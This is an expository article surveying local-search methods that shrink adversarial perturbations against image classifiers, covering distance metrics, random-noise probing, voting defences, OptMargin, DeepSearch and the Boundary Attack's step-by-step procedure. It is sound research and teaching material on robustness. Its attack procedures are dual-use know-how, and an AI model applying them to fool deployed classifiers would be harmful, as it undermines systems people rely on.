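# Local search around a known adversarial example for smaller adversarial perturbations

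## Adversarial examples, distances and the known starting point

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, but a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label they return. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a set of photographs correctly, then labelled them all as ostriches after an average distortion of about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

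The first adversarial example found for a picture may differ greatly from the original even when a much closer one exists. A local search starts from the known adversarial example, makes small alterations to it, and keeps an alteration if the result is still adversarial and closer to the original. The distance at which the search stops is an estimate of the smallest change that would make the picture adversarial.

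### Input space and the decision boundary

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. Colour pictures need three numbers per pixel. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2016) studies the network OverFeat on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. OverFeat takes colour pictures of 221 by 221 pixels, so its input space has 146,523 dimensions.

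The network computes one score per class for each point in this space and labels the point with the highest-scoring class. Points that share a label form regions, and the surfaces where regions meet are decision boundaries. According to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), if a network has smooth activation functions, the boundary it learns between two classes has, with probability 1, exactly one dimension fewer than the input space, just as a border on a flat map is a line. With more than two classes, the boundary is made up of such pieces, one for each pair of neighbouring regions.

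A local search needs only the part of this map that concerns one original input, which the network labels correctly. The adversarial region is the set of inputs that count as adversarial for that original. From here on, "decision boundary" means the surface between this region and the inputs that keep the original label. The perturbation is the number-by-number difference between an adversarial example and the original input.

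In an untargeted search, an example is adversarial if the model gives it any wrong label. A targeted search requires one particular wrong class, chosen beforehand, which is harder and usually takes a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an untargeted search can always be done by running a targeted search for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They regard this as slower but often more accurate. They found it too slow on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they sampled 100 target classes instead.

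### Three distances

The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single input value.

These distances can give very different values for the same change. Turning one pixel of a greyscale picture from black to white gives L0, L2 and L-infinity distances all equal to 1. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each also gives an L2 distance of 1, but an L0 distance of 100 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance best matches human perception, and note that none matches it perfectly.

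Papers also calculate these distances differently, so their figures can't always be compared directly. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an earlier attack they compare against, counts each colour separately, so one pixel can add 3 to the L0 distance. For L2, Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of the squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the root. Their average of 0.058 for a small MNIST network therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the square root of 784 is 28.

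### The smallest perturbation

Write x for the original input and δ for the perturbation. The untargeted problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖
subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)
and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every input value i.

Here ‖δ‖ is the chosen distance. The last line keeps every pixel value between black and white, so the result is a valid picture. A stored picture also allows only 256 brightness levels per value, but Carlini and Wagner ignore this while searching and round afterwards. Rounding can make a very small perturbation fail, in which case they change one pixel value at a time until it works again.

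Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state essentially the same problem that Szegedy and colleagues first posed thirteen years earlier, and note that it has no closed-form solution. The reason is the shape of the adversarial region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the adversarial region is convex, any point in it whose L2 distance small steps cannot reduce is the closest point overall. A linear classifier with two classes has a convex adversarial region, because everything on one side of a flat surface is adversarial. If the surface consists of the points z with w·z = t, the L2 distance from x to it is |t − w·x| divided by the length of w, ignoring the pixel limits. DeepFool, a 2016 attack, relies on this formula. It treats the network as linear, steps to where the flat boundary would be, and repeats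 until the label changes.

With three or more classes, the adversarial region is generally not convex. Tabacof and Valle write the condition for success as max(p₁ − p_c, …, pₙ − p_c) > 0, where p_c is the score of the correct class and the other scores belong to its rivals. The condition holds when any rival overtakes the correct class, so the region is a union of pieces, one per rival, and a union of convex pieces is generally not convex. For a linear classifier, one can still solve for each rival separately and compare the results. In a deep network, the pieces have curved boundaries, so even a search for one target class can end at a local minimum, an adversarial example that no small permitted step improves although a nearer one exists elsewhere.

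The L0 distance changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient methods. Checking every possibility is also infeasible, because an MNIST image has more than 10²² different sets of ten pixels.

In practice, researchers replace the hard condition on the label with a penalty. Tabacof and Valle minimise the length of the perturbation plus a constant C times a measure of how far the network's output is from the wanted wrong label. When C is zero, the best perturbation is zero. They start with a tiny C and double it until the method produces an adversarial example, then bisect between the largest C that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Each round starts from the previous round's perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues, who used a very similar procedure, observe that it would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but gives an approximation for neural networks.

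### A known adversarial example as an upper bound

An adversarial example at distance d proves that the minimal perturbation is at most d, however the example was found. A local search looks for a closer example to lower this bound, but any example it finds gives only another upper bound. Showing that no closer example exists requires a lower bound, which is a proof that all inputs within some radius keep the original label. Carlini and Wagner judged such proofs substantially harder to carry out.

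Loose upper bounds have misled people about robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, so distilled networks looked robust. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the older attacks had missed examples that existed.

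Measurements in 2026 are open to the same doubt. Scionis and colleagues stress that different methods, or different settings of one method, can return different distances for the same picture, and that a good robustness score may reflect a strong network or merely a weak attack. They therefore run a large pool of attacks and keep the shortest distance any of them finds for each input, which they call the attack frontier. This is the tightest bound the pool can supply, but it may still be larger than the true minimum.

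A known adversarial example at distance r from the original bounds the smallest adversarial distance and also narrows the search, since no point farther away than r can be the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner use this when they restart their gradient search. They draw new starting points at random from the ball of radius r around the original, where r is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

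The first adversarial example can be very crude. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, assume only that the searcher knows one perturbation, "however large", that works. For an untargeted search, they draw every pixel at random between 0 and 255 and redraw the whole picture until the network gives it a label other than the original one. For a targeted search, they start from any picture that the network already assigns to the target class. If that class is "bus", the picture may be an ordinary photograph of a bus that the network labels correctly, because "adversarial" here means only that the input meets the searcher's criterion.

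Eight years later, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described much the same routine as the usual workflow. The attacker finds an adversarial example from random noise or another image, runs a binary search on the line between it and the original, and then shortens the perturbation from there. The binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line with exactly one adversarial end, and repeats. Ten tests locate a boundary point to within a thousandth of the starting distance. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers have put most of their effort into the shortening and too little into the choice of start, since a random start tends to lie in a direction where the boundary is far away. Early measurements support this. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still correctly classified 51% of MNIST digits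 under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 fooled it every time.

### What the searcher can observe

How a search can proceed from its starting point depends on the searcher's access to the network. With full access to the weights, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the white-box setting, the searcher can compute gradients, which measure how fast each class score rises or falls as each input value changes. One calculation gives a promising direction in all 146,523 dimensions at once. With access to scores alone, the searcher has to estimate such a direction by changing the input a little and observing how the scores change. This can take many queries, each of which is a request for the network's output on one input.

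Label-only access is the most restrictive of the three. NIST calls attacks that use it decision-based, and Liu and colleagues call them hard-label. A small step well inside the adversarial region doesn't change the label, so the searcher sees no difference. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary, so label-only methods first move there, and Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack then takes a random walk along it. Brendel and colleagues note that some defences work by making gradients or scores useless to an attacker, for instance by adding steps that have no gradient. A label-only search is much less sensitive to these defences because it depends on where the boundary actually lies.

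The greedy "local search" in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) solves a different problem from searching around a known adversarial example. It starts from the clean image, changes the pixels that most reduce the score of the true class, and stops once the predicted label is wrong.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and their permitted range is wide enough not to matter. The original input is (0, 0), and an input is adversarial when 3a + 4b is at least 10, so the decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10. The known adversarial example is (4, 2), where 3a + 4b = 20.

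The simplest move is straight back toward the original. Halving both values gives (2, 1), where the sum is exactly 10, so shrinking any further along that line restores the original label. The L2 distance has fallen from 4.47 to 2.24. To reduce it further, the search must move sideways. A step to (2.1, 0.9) gives a sum of 9.9, which restores the original label. A step to (1.9, 1.1) gives 10.1, which is still adversarial, and reduces the distance to about 2.20. A searcher who sees only labels can find this direction by trial, while one with gradients can get it from the coefficients 3 and 4. Continuing this way leads to (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2.00. The line from the original to this point meets the boundary at a right angle, so no other adversarial point is as close.

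This progress does not reduce the L0 distance, since both pixels still differ from the original. An L0 search would go back to (4, 2) and try to reset whole pixels. Resetting a gives (0, 2), with a sum of 8, which fails, but resetting b gives (4, 0), with a sum of 12, which works.

| Point | How the search reaches it | L2 distance | L0 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | starting point | 4.47 | 2 |
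| (2, 1) | straight back toward the original | 2.24 | 2 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | along the boundary from (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | resetting b at the starting point | 4.00 | 1 |

Different searches suit the two distances, and running one after the other does not necessarily combine their benefits. At (1.2, 1.6), the best point for L2, resetting either pixel restores the original label because the sum becomes 6.4 or 3.6. The large value of a at the starting point adds unnecessary L2 distance, but it allows b to return to zero without restoring the original label.

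If the classifier also predicts a third class whenever a is at most −1.5, the point (−1.5, 0) is adversarial, with an L2 distance of 1.50 and an L0 distance of 1. Both distances are at least as small as any in the table. An L2 search that starts at (4, 2) and takes small steps along the first boundary still ends at (1.2, 1.6), because every small step from there either restores the original label or increases the distance.

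## What random probing finds around an adversarial example

The simplest way to explore the area around a known adversarial example is to add random noise to it and check how the network classifies the result. Tabacof and Valle did this in 2016, when it was still unclear whether adversarial images were parts of large regions or isolated points that only an optimiser with full access to the network could reach. They argued that isolated points would be much less worrying.

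### Noise around 125 adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle tested OverFeat on ImageNet and two classifiers on MNIST digits, a logistic regression (a linear classifier) with an error rate of about 7.5% and a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.8%. They used their penalty method to make 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For OverFeat, they used five photographs from each of five classes and five target labels for each photograph. For MNIST, they drew 125 digits at random and chose a random wrong label as the target for each.

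They then added Gaussian noise, which shifts every input value independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The noise level is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the perturbation's values, and it ranged from 1/32 to 32. At level 1, the noise is about as long as the perturbation. Length grows with the square root of variance, so across all levels the noise was between about 0.18 and 5.7 times as long as the perturbation. At each level they made 100 noisy copies and recorded whether the network returned the original label, the adversarial label or some other one. They repeated this around the original images.

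Noise pushed every copy of an adversarial image out of the adversarial region only when it was considerably stronger than the perturbation that created the image, especially on OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images lie in relatively dense regions, though these are less well-behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

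Results varied a lot between images. Some adversarial labels survived every noise level, and others disappeared under weak noise. On OverFeat, for nearly every image, either all 100 copies kept their label or all of them lost it. On MNIST the change was gradual. Under weak noise, more adversarial digits returned to the correct label with logistic regression than with the convolutional network, but under strong noise, more stayed adversarial with logistic regression.

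Much of the difference between MNIST and ImageNet may come from the number of dimensions alone. If the decision boundary near the adversarial example is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. For noise of length r in n dimensions, this component is typically about r/√n. With OverFeat's 146,523 dimensions, noise as long as the adversarial perturbation typically moves an image toward or away from the boundary by only about 0.26% of that length. An example that lies behind the boundary by just 1% of the perturbation's length would then change label in only about one noisy copy in 10,000. On MNIST the typical movement is 3.6%, and an example at the same relative distance would change label in 39% of copies. An adversarial image can therefore keep its label under almost all noise of this length and still be very close to the boundary.

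A flat boundary can't explain everything, however, because noise would push at most half of the copies back across it, yet some OverFeat images lost their label in every copy. Tabacof and Valle also tried noise modelled on the pixel values of the perturbations, which had the same variance but more extreme values. On MNIST it acted much like Gaussian noise, but on OverFeat it changed labels more easily. Near a flat boundary the two kinds of noise should act almost alike, at least if many pixels matter, because the sum of many small independent shifts roughly follows a bell curve with either kind. So the boundary around OverFeat's adversarial images is probably curved.

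### Why more adversarial examples are not nearer ones

These probes found thousands of new adversarial images, but almost none of them can have been closer to the original. Let the perturbation δ have length D, and let s be a random step of length r at an angle θ to it. The new perturbation has the squared length

‖δ + s‖² = D² + 2Dr cos θ + r²,

which is less than D² only if cos θ < −r/(2D). The step must point back toward the original, and by more than a little. In high dimensions a random direction hardly ever does. The cosine of its angle to any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and closely follows a bell curve. The chance that the step shortens the perturbation is therefore about Φ(−√n · r/(2D)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

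| Input | Dimensions | Chance for r = 0.01D | Chance for r = 0.1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 44% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels, in colour) | 3,072 | 39% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 2.6% | less than 1 in 10⁸⁰ |

Even the weakest noise in the 2016 experiment, about 0.18D, had less than a 1% chance of moving an MNIST adversarial example closer to its original, and practically no chance on OverFeat. At level 1, a typical noisy copy is 1.41 times as far from the original as the adversarial example is.

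Shorter steps succeed more often, but each success gains less. The best compromise is a step of about 1.2D/√n, which shortens the perturbation by an average of roughly 0.2D/n per attempt if the searcher rejects every step that lengthens it. At that rate, halving the perturbation takes about 2,700 attempts on MNIST and more than 500,000 on ImageNet photographs of the usual size.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every shorter perturbation is still adversarial. Close to the boundary, most are not, since shortening the perturbation moves the input back toward the region with the original label. Practical searches therefore combine random noise with a step toward the original input.

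### Taking a vote among the neighbours

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, also sampled points around adversarial examples, but found that the network mostly labelled them correctly. From a single MNIST image of a zero, they made 27 adversarial examples with Carlini and Wagner's attacks, one for each of the nine wrong digits under each of three distance metrics. Around each example they drew 10,000 points from a box in which every pixel can move by up to 0.3 in either direction. For most of the 27, the network labelled the majority of these points as zeros.

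The noise was strong, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of what Tabacof and Valle reported. A random point in the box lies about 4.85 from the centre. The average perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's targeted L2 attack on the same network was only 2.01, so the probes were about 2.4 times as long. Many labels also changed under noise of that strength in the 2016 experiment. In addition, a single image of a zero is weak evidence about adversarial examples in general.

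Cao and Gong used this observation to build a defence. Their region-based classifier draws 1,000 points from a box around the input and returns the most common label among them. They chose the largest box that did not reduce accuracy on a validation set of clean images. Each value could move by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10. The attacks below all had a 100% success rate against the ordinary networks.

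| Attack, made for the ordinary network | Success against the vote, MNIST | Success against the vote, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2, targeted | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, targeted | 19.1% | 6.3% |
| Jacobian-based Saliency Map, targeted | 53% | 78% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, untargeted | 19% | 16% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0, untargeted | 95% | 41% |

Among the targeted L0 attacks on MNIST, the saliency attack survived the vote far more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack, although it changed more pixels (72.3 on average, compared with 18.8). Cao and Gong suspect that the larger perturbation moves the image deeper into the adversarial region. If so, a local search that makes a perturbation as small as possible also makes it easier to undo.

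An attacker who knows about the vote can beat it with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which has a confidence setting that requires the wrong class to lead by a chosen margin. With a high enough margin the attack beat the vote every time, but the perturbations were 70% longer on MNIST and 100% longer on CIFAR-10. The increase is smaller if the attacker picks the setting that gives the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The average on MNIST is then 2.65, compared with 2.01 without the vote. Cao and Gong reply that many of their high-confidence digits had changed so much that people would struggle to recognise them. That objection is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average perturbation was only 0.26 even against the vote.

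### Boundary distances in many directions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built an attack called OptMargin to beat the vote more cheaply. It looks for an image x′ that gets a wrong label in 20 versions at once: x′ itself and 19 copies, each shifted by a fixed random vector. The 19 vectors have equal length and stand at right angles to one another. OptMargin minimises

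‖x′ − x‖² + c(ℓ₁(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′)),

where ℓᵢ is the lead that the correct class still has in version i, or zero once a wrong class has overtaken it. The constant c sets the weight of success against closeness.

Twenty versions were enough to beat a region-based classifier that drew 100 points. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% on ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples to 1% on OptMargin examples for MNIST, and from 71% to 5% for CIFAR-10. The OptMargin perturbations were 2.2 times as long as the ordinary ones on MNIST and 1.4 times as long on CIFAR-10. In a smaller trial with 450 ImageNet photographs, which He and colleagues call preliminary, OptMargin reduced the classifier's accuracy from 64% to 16% with perturbations about 1.9 times as long.

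They then mapped the surroundings of clean and adversarial images over greater distances. From each image, they moved in a straight line until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. On MNIST they did this in 1,568 directions, going both ways along 784 perpendicular directions, and on CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 random perpendicular directions.

A short move in most directions from an ordinary Carlini–Wagner example led back to the original class. Clean images could be moved farther before the predicted class changed, and on MNIST the regions around them belonged to several different classes. This difference in neighbouring classes between clean and adversarial images was weaker on CIFAR-10. OptMargin examples could be moved farther than ordinary adversarial examples, but not as far as clean images.

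The measurements are coarse, though. He et al. give distances as a root mean square, which is the L2 distance divided by √n. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they checked the label every 2 units. The average ordinary perturbation was only 0.824 units long, so even the first check was 2.4 times that distance away. These measurements are enough to explain why the vote works, but they don't locate the boundary precisely enough to show how far behind it an adversarial example lies.

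He and colleagues also trained a second network to recognise adversarial inputs from the list of distances and the mix of neighbouring classes. On MNIST it correctly identified at least 90.4% of clean images, of ordinary adversarial examples and of OptMargin examples, so looking farther from each input revealed differences that the vote missed. The method needs many queries and took up to about 70 seconds of computing per image in the slowest case. They left open whether a better attack could imitate the surroundings of a clean image.

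### What errors in noise say about the nearest adversarial example

Noise around the original image can also serve to estimate how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a flat boundary at distance d. If every input value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solved for the distance, this gives

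d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, for example, d is about 0.23. This doesn't depend on the number of dimensions n, but the noisy copies' distance from the original does. That distance is about σ√n, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture. If a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of the copies at that distance, it must therefore have an adversarial example more than twenty times closer.

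To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate. They compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. This attack follows the gradient in repeated steps and stays within a fixed radius of the original image. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance was close to what the noise level predicted for a flat boundary. However, the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

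In one experiment, averaging random errors produced a fairly close adversarial example. Noise with σ = 0.05 was added to a CIFAR-10 picture, giving an error rate of about 1.7%, and a large number of the misclassified copies were averaged. A single copy is about 2.8 from the original, but the average was still misclassified at a distance of only 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the gradient attack. Averaging works because the misclassified copies tend to share a shift toward the boundary, while the rest of their noise cancels out. The average of many copies therefore indicates the boundary's direction quite well, even though a single copy reveals very little about it.

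Errors found with random noise can also steer a search toward a different class from that of the nearest adversarial example. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle example at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an example labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A local search that starts from the poodle error and must keep that label would miss the indri example.

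Ford and colleagues found an exception to the rule in an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples. The network resisted small L-infinity changes, apparently because it had learned to treat pixels as either black or white. But its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

Ford and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about the boundary's shape, that if a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compact a region of given probability can be under a Gaussian distribution. The result does not limit the distance from the clean image to an error, which a local search tries to reduce.

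Later work stressed that random noise rarely finds these errors. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a network for each pair. They took images for which an attack had succeeded and gave each 2,000 random perturbations. With noise up to twice as long as the adversarial perturbation, 0.17% of the test images changed label even once. The figure was 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at ten times. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, it was 2.5% at ten times the length. Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary the chance of a random error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, and they consider noise an inefficient test for adversarial examples.

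These results conflict less than they seem to. The formula above implies that an error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times. It is more surprising that they found so many errors. If the boundary were flat and as far away as their adversarial examples, noise ten times that distance would produce practically no errors in 2,000 attempts. Either their attack missed closer adversarial examples, or the boundaries aren't flat at that scale.

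The two papers disagree about training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to adversarial examples, while Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy without significantly reducing the share of vulnerable images. They measured slightly different things, since training can move adversarial examples somewhat farther from the original images and still leave nearly every image with one.

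### Attacking the adversarial example again

If an adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, a second attack should undo it far more efficiently than random noise. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses this to recover the original label. The defender has the network's weights and knows that the image is adversarial, but has never seen the original image. The method runs an ordinary untargeted attack on the adversarial image, lowering the score of its current label until another label scores higher, and the defender uses that new label as a guess at the original.

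Morimoto and colleagues tried this on 1,000 untargeted examples for each combination of seven attacks and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The guess was right more than 90% of the time for every combination, and nearly always for Carlini–Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation had an L2 length of 0.157, and the second attack, DeepFool, reversed its effect with a change of about 0.0003. The method also corrected at least 91% of the examples from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's greedy search, which isn't designed to end near the boundary.

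They also tested a vote among 25 noisy copies, whose success depended heavily on the length of the noise. For Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, the vote recovered 4% of the labels with noise of length 0.001, 79% with 0.1, 82% with 1 and 15% with 10. Very short noise stays inside the adversarial region, and very long noise reaches other classes. Since a flat boundary would give such a vote at best an even chance, Morimoto and colleagues infer that the adversarial region bulges toward the original class. A slight bulge can be enough, because a vote of 25 succeeds nine times out of ten when a little over 60% of the copies have the right label.

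Targeted examples are harder to correct, because the region of a third class may lie between the example and the original class. After HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, the method recovered 73% to 82% of ImageNet labels when the target was the class that the network ranked second, and 52% to 57% when it was the class ranked fifth. For examples from a targeted single-step gradient attack on MNIST, the rate fell from about 99% to 17%.

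The method also needs a reliable detector to run first, because a second attack on a clean image turns it into an adversarial example. With an existing detector that measures how easily an attack changes the label, the combination that did best on adversarial CIFAR-10 images labelled 90.4% of them correctly, but only 85.7% of clean ones. None of the attacks in these tests tried to evade the correction. OptMargin had already shown in 2018 that an attacker can place adversarial examples some distance from the decision boundary, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who knows about it.

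The paper's most useful measurement for local search is the direction of the second attack. At a local minimum of the L2 distance, the shortest path back across a smooth boundary points straight at the original, unless the limits on pixel values prevent this, so the cosine between that path and the reversed perturbation is 1. With DeepFool as the second attack, Morimoto and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.89 on MNIST, 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on ImageNet for Carlini–Wagner examples, which suggests that the Carlini–Wagner attack had come close to a local minimum. For HopSkipJump examples, the average cosines were 0.83, 0.34 and 0.01. The HopSkipJump examples on ImageNet lay only about 0.0001 from the boundary, but their average distance from the originals was 23.1, about 150 times that of the Carlini–Wagner examples.

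## Moving back toward the original by straight line and random walk

The simplest way to shorten a known perturbation is to follow the straight line from the starting point back to the original.

### Binary search along the line

The search starts from an adversarial point x′ at distance D from the original input x. Every point on the line between them has the form x + t(x′ − x), with t between 0 and 1, and lies at distance tD from x. The binary search keeps two points on this line, one with the original label and a farther one that is adversarial. Each query halves the gap between them, so after k queries they are D/2ᵏ apart, and the search returns the adversarial one. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

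The search always returns an adversarial point that is no farther from the original than the starting point and is within D/2ᵏ of a place where the line crosses the decision boundary. That crossing may not be the one nearest the original. Suppose the points on the line are adversarial for t from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1. The first query, at t = 0.5, returns the original label, so the search discards the half of the line nearer the original and ends near 0.7. Testing points outward from the original in steps of 0.001 would find the crossing at 0.3, but would take about 300 queries.

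Even when the line crosses the boundary only once, much closer adversarial examples may exist in other directions. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, a line at an angle φ to the shortest path meets it at distance d/cos φ. In the example with two pixels, the angle was 27°, so the line met the boundary 12% farther away than the closest point. For a random direction in n dimensions, cos φ is about 1/√n, so the line meets the boundary at about √n times the minimal distance. √n is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels. Real boundaries aren't flat over such distances, but Brendel and colleagues also describe the perturbations found by line searches in random directions as orders of magnitude larger than those from typical gradient attacks.

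Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) present *Foolbox*, a software library with several of these line searches. One adds Gaussian noise, another blurs the image and a third lowers its contrast. Each looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Rauber and colleagues consider finding the true minimum "close to impossible" in practice and, like Scionis and colleagues later, recommend running many attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation.

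### DeepSearch's repeated projection

One remedy is to search again from the point where the straight line stops. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) does this for the L-infinity distance, using the network's scores but not its gradients. The inputs within L-infinity distance d of the original form a cube. DeepSearch tries each input value at the lower and upper end of its permitted range to find which end brings the highest-scoring wrong class closer to outscoring the correct one. It then sets all values to their better ends at once, which gives a corner of the cube. If the corner isn't adversarial, it repeats the procedure from there.

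Once a corner is adversarial, refinement begins:

1. A binary search finds the smallest cube around the original for which the projected example is still adversarial. Projection moves every value to the nearest end of its new, narrower range. Since every value of a corner differs from the original by the same amount, this shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion, so the example moves straight back toward the original.
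2. DeepSearch looks for another adversarial corner of this smaller cube, starting from the projected example.
3. If it finds one, it returns to the first step with the new corner. Otherwise it keeps the projected example. In the experiments, it also stopped once a round no longer reduced the distance by at least 0.001, on a scale where the pixel range is 1.

For a linear classifier with two classes, a single projection gives the exact L-infinity minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a corner has the lowest score for the original class in the large cube, its projection has the lowest score in any smaller one. In the two-pixel example, where an input is adversarial if 3a + 4b is at least 10, the corner (4, 4) projects to about (1.43, 1.43), and every adversarial point changes at least one pixel by at least that much. In a deep network, a different corner may be better in the smaller cube,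 so DeepSearch searches again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,085 MNIST digits and 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures that their networks classified correctly. They measured the average L-infinity distance as a percentage of each picture's largest pixel value, so the figures below are reductions in that distance, not in L2 or L0.

| Dataset | Size of the first cube | Reduction after one round | Reduction after repeated rounds |
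|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15 to 0.4, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 3–22% | 4–28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 to 32, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 4–12% | 5–13% |

Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points, but percentage points fit much better. A CIFAR-10 cube of size 12 allows changes of 4.7% of the pixel range, and one of size 32 allows 12.5%, so on that reading the refinement would remove nearly all of the starting distance in both cases. On MNIST, a single round would reduce a starting distance of 0.15 to 0.12 and one of 0.4 to 0.18, while repeated refinement would reduce them to about 0.11 and 0.12. The first return along the straight line would then account for most of the reduction, and further rounds would matter mainly when the starting point is far from the original.

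The binary search adds few queries. It can locate the boundary on the line in ten, while one pass of the corner search takes two per input value, or 1,568 on MNIST. Changing pixels in random groups reduces the number of queries, but with groups of up to 256 pixels, the final distances on MNIST rose by 4–20%.

DeepSearch also ended slightly closer to the original than the Basic Iterative Method, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. That comparison favours DeepSearch, because Zhang and colleagues refined only their own method's results, although a binary search back toward the original works with any attack. The results are also poor starting bounds for other distances. If all 784 values of an MNIST digit change by 0.12, the L2 distance is 3.4, compared with an average of 2.0 for Carlini and Wagner's targeted L2 attack.

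### The steps of the Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack reduces the L2 distance and needs only labels. It combines a random sideways movement with a small movement toward the original. Let D be the current distance, δ the relative length of the sideways step and ε the relative length of the inward step. Brendel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They begin with a known adversarial example, either random noise or a picture of the target class.
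2. They draw Gaussian noise, rescale it to length δD and clip it so that no pixel leaves its permitted range.
3. They add this noise to the current adversarial example and project the result onto the sphere of radius D around the original. The new point is as far from the original as the old one, but in a slightly different direction.
4. They query the network. If the sideways step has restored the original label, they reject it and draw another.
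5. If the point is still adversarial, they move it toward the original by εD and query again. They accept the new point if it is still adversarial.
6. They adjust δ and ε according to how often recent steps succeeded, and repeat from the second step.

Ideally, every proposal would come from the most random distribution over steps that shorten the perturbation by exactly ε and respect the pixel limits. Brendel and colleagues found this distribution hard to sample from, so they approximated it with the Gaussian draw and the projection.

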